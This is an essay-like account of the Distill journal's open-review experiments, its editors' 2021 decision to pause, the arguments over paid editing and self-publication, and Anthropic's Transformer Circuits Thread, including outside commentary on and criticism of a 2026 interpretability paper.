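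The replies also addressed the substance of the criticism. Eric Wallace had shown that a model can learn from another model's mistakes, and suggested that the MIT result might be a case of one model copying another. The MIT group answered with Nakkiran's images, whose labels also matched the first model's predictions. A new model trained on those images did not recover what the first had learned. One critic's experiment thus helped to answer another's objection, which would have been unlikely if each had sent a confidential report to an editor.

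All this took three months from the paper's publication, about the upper end of Distill's estimate for ordinary peer review. The editors later wrote that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" when a paper matters to the field and their review counts as a scientific contribution. The discussion supports their claim, but the case was favourable because researchers were already arguing about the paper, and its authors had released their code, models and data, which made it much easier to test. An article about ten neurons would have attracted fewer volunteer reviewers.

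The discussion wasn't wholly independent of Distill either. Goh, who wrote two of the six comments, had already published in the journal and later co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah. Gilmer, who co-wrote another comment, had served as an acting editor. But the paper discussed came from a different group that had no control over which criticisms Distill published.

The Circuits thread had a far larger audience to draw on, and its editors relied on volunteers for commentary. In 2019 they had invited particular people to comment, edited the comments and given each one its own permanent identifier, so that the critics had a publication to show for their weeks of work. Menard and Wandell had already done some of the critical reading that the thread needed, and the editors could have asked them to write it up.

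## Why the editors stopped in 2021, and whether their reasons hold

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editorial team announced that it was "quite burnt out" and would stop taking new submissions for at least a year. Papers already under review and the two threads could continue, and the team might still publish an occasional commentary. Everyone else could copy the journal's template and publish their articles online themselves or send them to a venue such as VISxAI, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI.

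The editors considered handing Distill to someone else but decided against it. They wrote that much of its value lay in illustrating a "weird and idiosyncratic vision", which they felt protective of. They would rather preserve the journal as it was than keep it going with worse editing.

The only later entries in Distill's article list are the two introductions to graph neural networks. Distill now calls the hiatus indefinite on its submission page.

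### The editors' argument

Most of the announcement argued against running Distill as a journal. The founders had expected that a peer-reviewed venue would win academic credit for unusual work, and that this credit would lead people to produce more of it. After four years the editors no longer believed either claim. They now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal's name did nothing to persuade conservative ones. They also thought the lack of a venue was not the main obstacle for authors, since few people had both the scientific and the design skills to make such an article, and those who did still needed a great deal of time.

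The editors did think Distill had done a lot of good. In the Distill announcement, they credited its mentoring, its template (which many outside authors used), the articles by people involved in it, and the encouragement and community it gave authors. None of these requires a journal, and the editors thought that being a journal got in the way. A good mentor picks people with similar interests and takes on only as many as they can help, but an editor can't choose who submits. The 2018 reform had also left editors judging authors they had mentored.

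The editors wrote that conflicting goals and unachievable goals are both major risk factors for burnout, and that they had many of each. They wanted to mentor people whose submissions they might have to reject, and to write beautiful articles for a journal that was supposed to be independent of its writers. Their standards also led them to spend 50 or more hours editing some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They had never settled how much they owed to an author who submitted something, so they constantly felt that they were falling short.

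The editors were overworked, which slowed reviews. The founders had imagined a fast process with editors deeply involved, but by 2021 authors were getting something closer to an ordinary journal, and the editors weren't sure the result was worth the wait. They also worried that Distill's existence might be discouraging someone who could run a better version. Others were citing Distill as proof of what a journal could do, which concerned the editors because they no longer believed in the model and knew they couldn't sustain the editing.

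The worry about deterring successors is the least convincing part of the editors' reasoning. An indefinite hiatus leaves the journal's name and prestige in place, and the editors had just declined to give it to anyone who might have run it better. There is also little sign that anyone was waiting to start a successor. The Alignment Journal did not begin inviting submissions until 2026, and it covers only AI alignment. Pollock (2025), the founder of the Open Knowledge Foundation, called Distill "amazing" in a short note on publishing research on the web, but used the past tense, and the newer example beside it came from a company.

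### Whether journal status mattered

In August 2018, Distill's editors reported 2.9 million views, or about 240,000 per paper. They believed then that the journal's main service was to legitimise non-traditional research. Three years later they thought its status as a journal had made little difference.

The figures fit both views. They show that people read and cited the articles, but not whether fewer would have done so if the articles had appeared on personal websites. The citation ranking has another problem, because the editors counted Distill's citations with Google Scholar, which includes preprints and theses, but compared the journal with others in a more selective index.

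A fair test would compare similar articles by the same people inside and outside the journal. The closest example is Olah's old blog, which attracted many readers without a journal. But the founders had wanted a journal mainly so that hiring committees would give credit for this work, and page views don't show whether committees gave that credit.

The editors offered only their own impression of hiring committees. They did not survey universities or give an example of one that had counted or ignored a Distill article. Their impression deserves some weight because they had dealt with authors for four years, but Olah and Carter had spent those years at Google and OpenAI, where a career depends much less on journal publications than at a university. Dividing institutions into liberal and conservative also leaves out the ones in between, where peer review might have persuaded a single sceptical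 committee member.

The editors' claim about supply has better support. If the lack of a venue had been the main obstacle, Distill should have attracted plenty of good finished articles. But it published about six entries a year, and the editors put dozens of hours into some of them. Greydanus prepared for one article by re-reading a standard textbook on reinforcement learning and watching a lecture course, then deleted everything and started again a couple of times. Greydanus recommended the experience, saying it makes you a better researcher. This fits the editors' view that authors got more from the mentoring than from the journal's name, though Greydanus later helped draft the announcement and so is not a neutral source.

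### Whether paid editors would have saved it

Some readers of the announcement disagreed with the editors about why Distill had stopped. In *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that Distill's problems were operational and looked "entirely fixable by money". The commenter saw no sense in senior researchers spending 50 hours on somebody else's draft when a journal could hire junior machine learning practitioners and web designers to do it.

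Another commenter replied that a journal like this needs at least two full-time editors committed to its mission, and that anyone who tried it part-time would soon burn out. The commenter said the work takes taste as well as skill, and that for about the first six months, supervising junior people who lacked that taste would take more work than doing everything alone. The commenter thought an editor would be ten times more likely to succeed with a skilled co-founder who shared the vision, a period of full-time work and a plan for training others. The commenter later decided this had been too negative, and would have been excited to see someone try again with proper funding.

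Rough arithmetic supports the case for paid staff. At 80 hours per article, the top of the range the editors gave in 2018, mentoring for six articles a year would take 480 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time job. Handling rejected submissions, finding reviewers and maintaining the software would add to that, but two full-time editors could probably have done all of this work. For two or three volunteers, mentoring alone would have taken three to five hours each a week on top of a research job.

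Money would therefore have dealt with the overload and the slow reviews. It would also have helped with the conflict between mentoring and judging, since one paid editor could have mentored an author while the other made the decision. The editors had considered a version of this, in which the mentor became a co-author and another editor took over, but they pointed out that critics could still accuse the journal of favouring its own people. Such accusations could have damaged the journal's reputation, but that would have been a smaller loss than losing the journal.

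Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors took this as a sign that Distill's structure was partly to blame. But the volunteers were all working unpaid alongside other jobs, so their burnout is equally good evidence for the staffing explanation. The editors did not discuss paying anyone in either the 2018 update or the 2021 announcement. The founders had found $125,000 for the Distill Prize, and that sum might have paid one editor with the right skills for about a year.

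Finding the right people would have been harder. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a different journal, estimated that administration would be a full-time or part-time job and that building the website would take one person or a small team six months to a year. Its author offered to review papers but did not want to do either job. The second commenter on the forum had likewise observed that researchers would mostly rather do research than manage a journal.

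### The case for self-publication

The editors thought most papers would be better off without a journal. Authors could put them on one-off websites or, if someone built it, on a "Distill Arxiv", a preprint server for interactive articles. David Ha, who had co-written one of Distill's first articles, had already shown how to use one-off websites. He and various collaborators used the Distill template and free web hosting to publish articles, including "World Models", on standalone sites rather than on any one author's or institution's own site.

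Self-publication is fast, and authors don't have to fit a journal's scope or format. Distill's editors also argued that it leads to better reviewing. At a journal, authors have the most at stake but the least control, and the editors and overworked reviewers don't share their urgency. When authors ask colleagues for comments instead, they are motivated to keep the process moving, and the colleagues can concentrate on helping because they don't have to decide whether the paper is published.

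The editors conceded that journal review has benefits. It can stop misinformation and results that nobody can reproduce, spare readers papers that aren't worth their time, and give junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere. It also makes rival groups engage with each other's criticism, and it may be fairer when authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. But the editors doubted that journals did any of this well enough to justify the effort. They wrote that for every paper on which the public needs protection from error, there are thousands whose only audience is the few researchers who would be asked to review them. They wanted to reserve serious review for the important and controversial papers, as they had in the 2019 discussion.

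Machine learning was already moving in the direction the editors favored. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how even experienced researchers in the field have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, because peer review can't keep up with the research. But informal review, as the editors pictured it, depends on having knowledgeable colleagues who are willing to help. It does nothing for a junior researcher without them, and the editors offered such people only the hope of finding something better later. Distill also brought its authors an audience, by its own account "tens of thousands of people" per article, while a new one-off website starts with none.

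### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill's founders took their own advice. In December 2021, less than six months after the announcement, the interpretability team at Anthropic opened a website for its research on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The team wrote on the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it would previously have submitted this work to Distill and was now following Ha's example. The site was still active in 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists more than 50 items dated up to July of that year, including some software and cross-posts, and 19 of them are collections of short updates.

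Olah helped launch the Thread, according to *Transformer Circuits*, a post on the Alignment Forum, and was still writing for it in July 2025. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), published that month, examined weights that make a network's circuits hard to read. Carter joined too, and was one of four core contributors to *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). A hiring notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 lists the two founders first. The team then had 17 people, about a third of the full-time jobs it estimated existed in its field. Olah and Carter had edited Distill in their spare time, but were now producing similar articles as part of a paid job with many colleagues. The Thread's survival therefore supports the forum commenters as much as the case for self-publication.

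Some posts credit an internal editor. Adam Jermyn edited an essay by Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024. In the May 2026 update, Harish Kamath edited a post that Nick Turner had co-written, and in the June 2026 update, Turner edited one that Kamath had co-written. This may well improve the writing, but Distill's rules would have barred both from editing each other's work, because an acting editor had to be at arm's length from the authors. The updates do solve a problem that Distill's editors raised in 2018 and left open, that high standards discouraged people from sharing early results. The team asks readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

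Anthropic went much further to get outside comments on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the Thread published in July 2026. The researchers had found a small set of internal patterns in Claude, Anthropic's language model, each of which makes Claude more likely to use a particular word later. Claude uses these patterns to reason silently. In one experiment, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The researchers compared the set of patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information consciously available in the brain.

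The researchers invited to comment on the paper reviewed it as thoroughly as most journals could expect of their reviewers, and their comments came out with it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory; four researchers who study possible consciousness in AI; and Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic before publication, and the paper changed partly as a result. For instance, after they objected that the draft did not show the all-or-nothing switch by which information enters human awareness, Anthropic's team added an analysis in which Claude, given ambiguous evidence, quickly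 settled on one interpretation. Nanda repeated the core experiments on a different company's open model and got the same main results, though he was not convinced of all the finer claims.

However, Anthropic picked the commentators, and none of them could reject the paper or require changes. Dehaene and Naccache were judging how well a model matched their own theory. Nanda had been at Anthropic in 2021 and helped launch the Thread. In Distill's 2019 discussion, Olah edited the comments but was not an author of the paper.

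The sharpest criticism appeared elsewhere, in the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. Hoel argued that the team had searched for whatever Claude was ready to report, so it was unsurprising that they found things that behave like reportable thoughts. He also noted that the paper shows a sharp division of the network into three zones in only one model. Someone who ran Anthropic's published code on several open models did not find the division there, though Hoel cautioned that this was an early result and not an exact replication. He doubted that the paper would ever go through peer review, and thought the difference between press releases and research was "getting thinner and thinner".

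Anthropic's release of the code allowed outsiders to make such checks within days, which counts in favour of self-publication. But Hoel complained that the company had not released enough detail for a full replication, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself. An independent editor could have asked for more detail, or for a title that did not refer to "language models" in general, though it is less certain that the editor would have sent the paper to Hoel.

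The paper found readers easily, and Axios covered it on the day of publication in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). This supports the editors' view that research can reach people without a journal, but Hoel attributed much of the attention to Anthropic's fame, its designers and its social media reach. An equally good article from a small university would have none of these.

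The Thread's greatest weakness is that it isn't a neutral venue, because it belongs to one company. Its authors said at the start that they might add collaborations with other institutions, and there have been some. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists Harvard as well as Anthropic among its affiliations. Anthropic's researchers have also used the updates to recommend work by other groups. But when the interpretability company Goodfire reproduced one of the Thread's methods on a small model, it published the result, *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, on its own site. In 2017 Olah had complained that company blogs play down individuals and shut out collaborators from elsewhere. The Thread gives its individual authors full credit, but researchers at a rival laboratory have little reason to want their best work on it.
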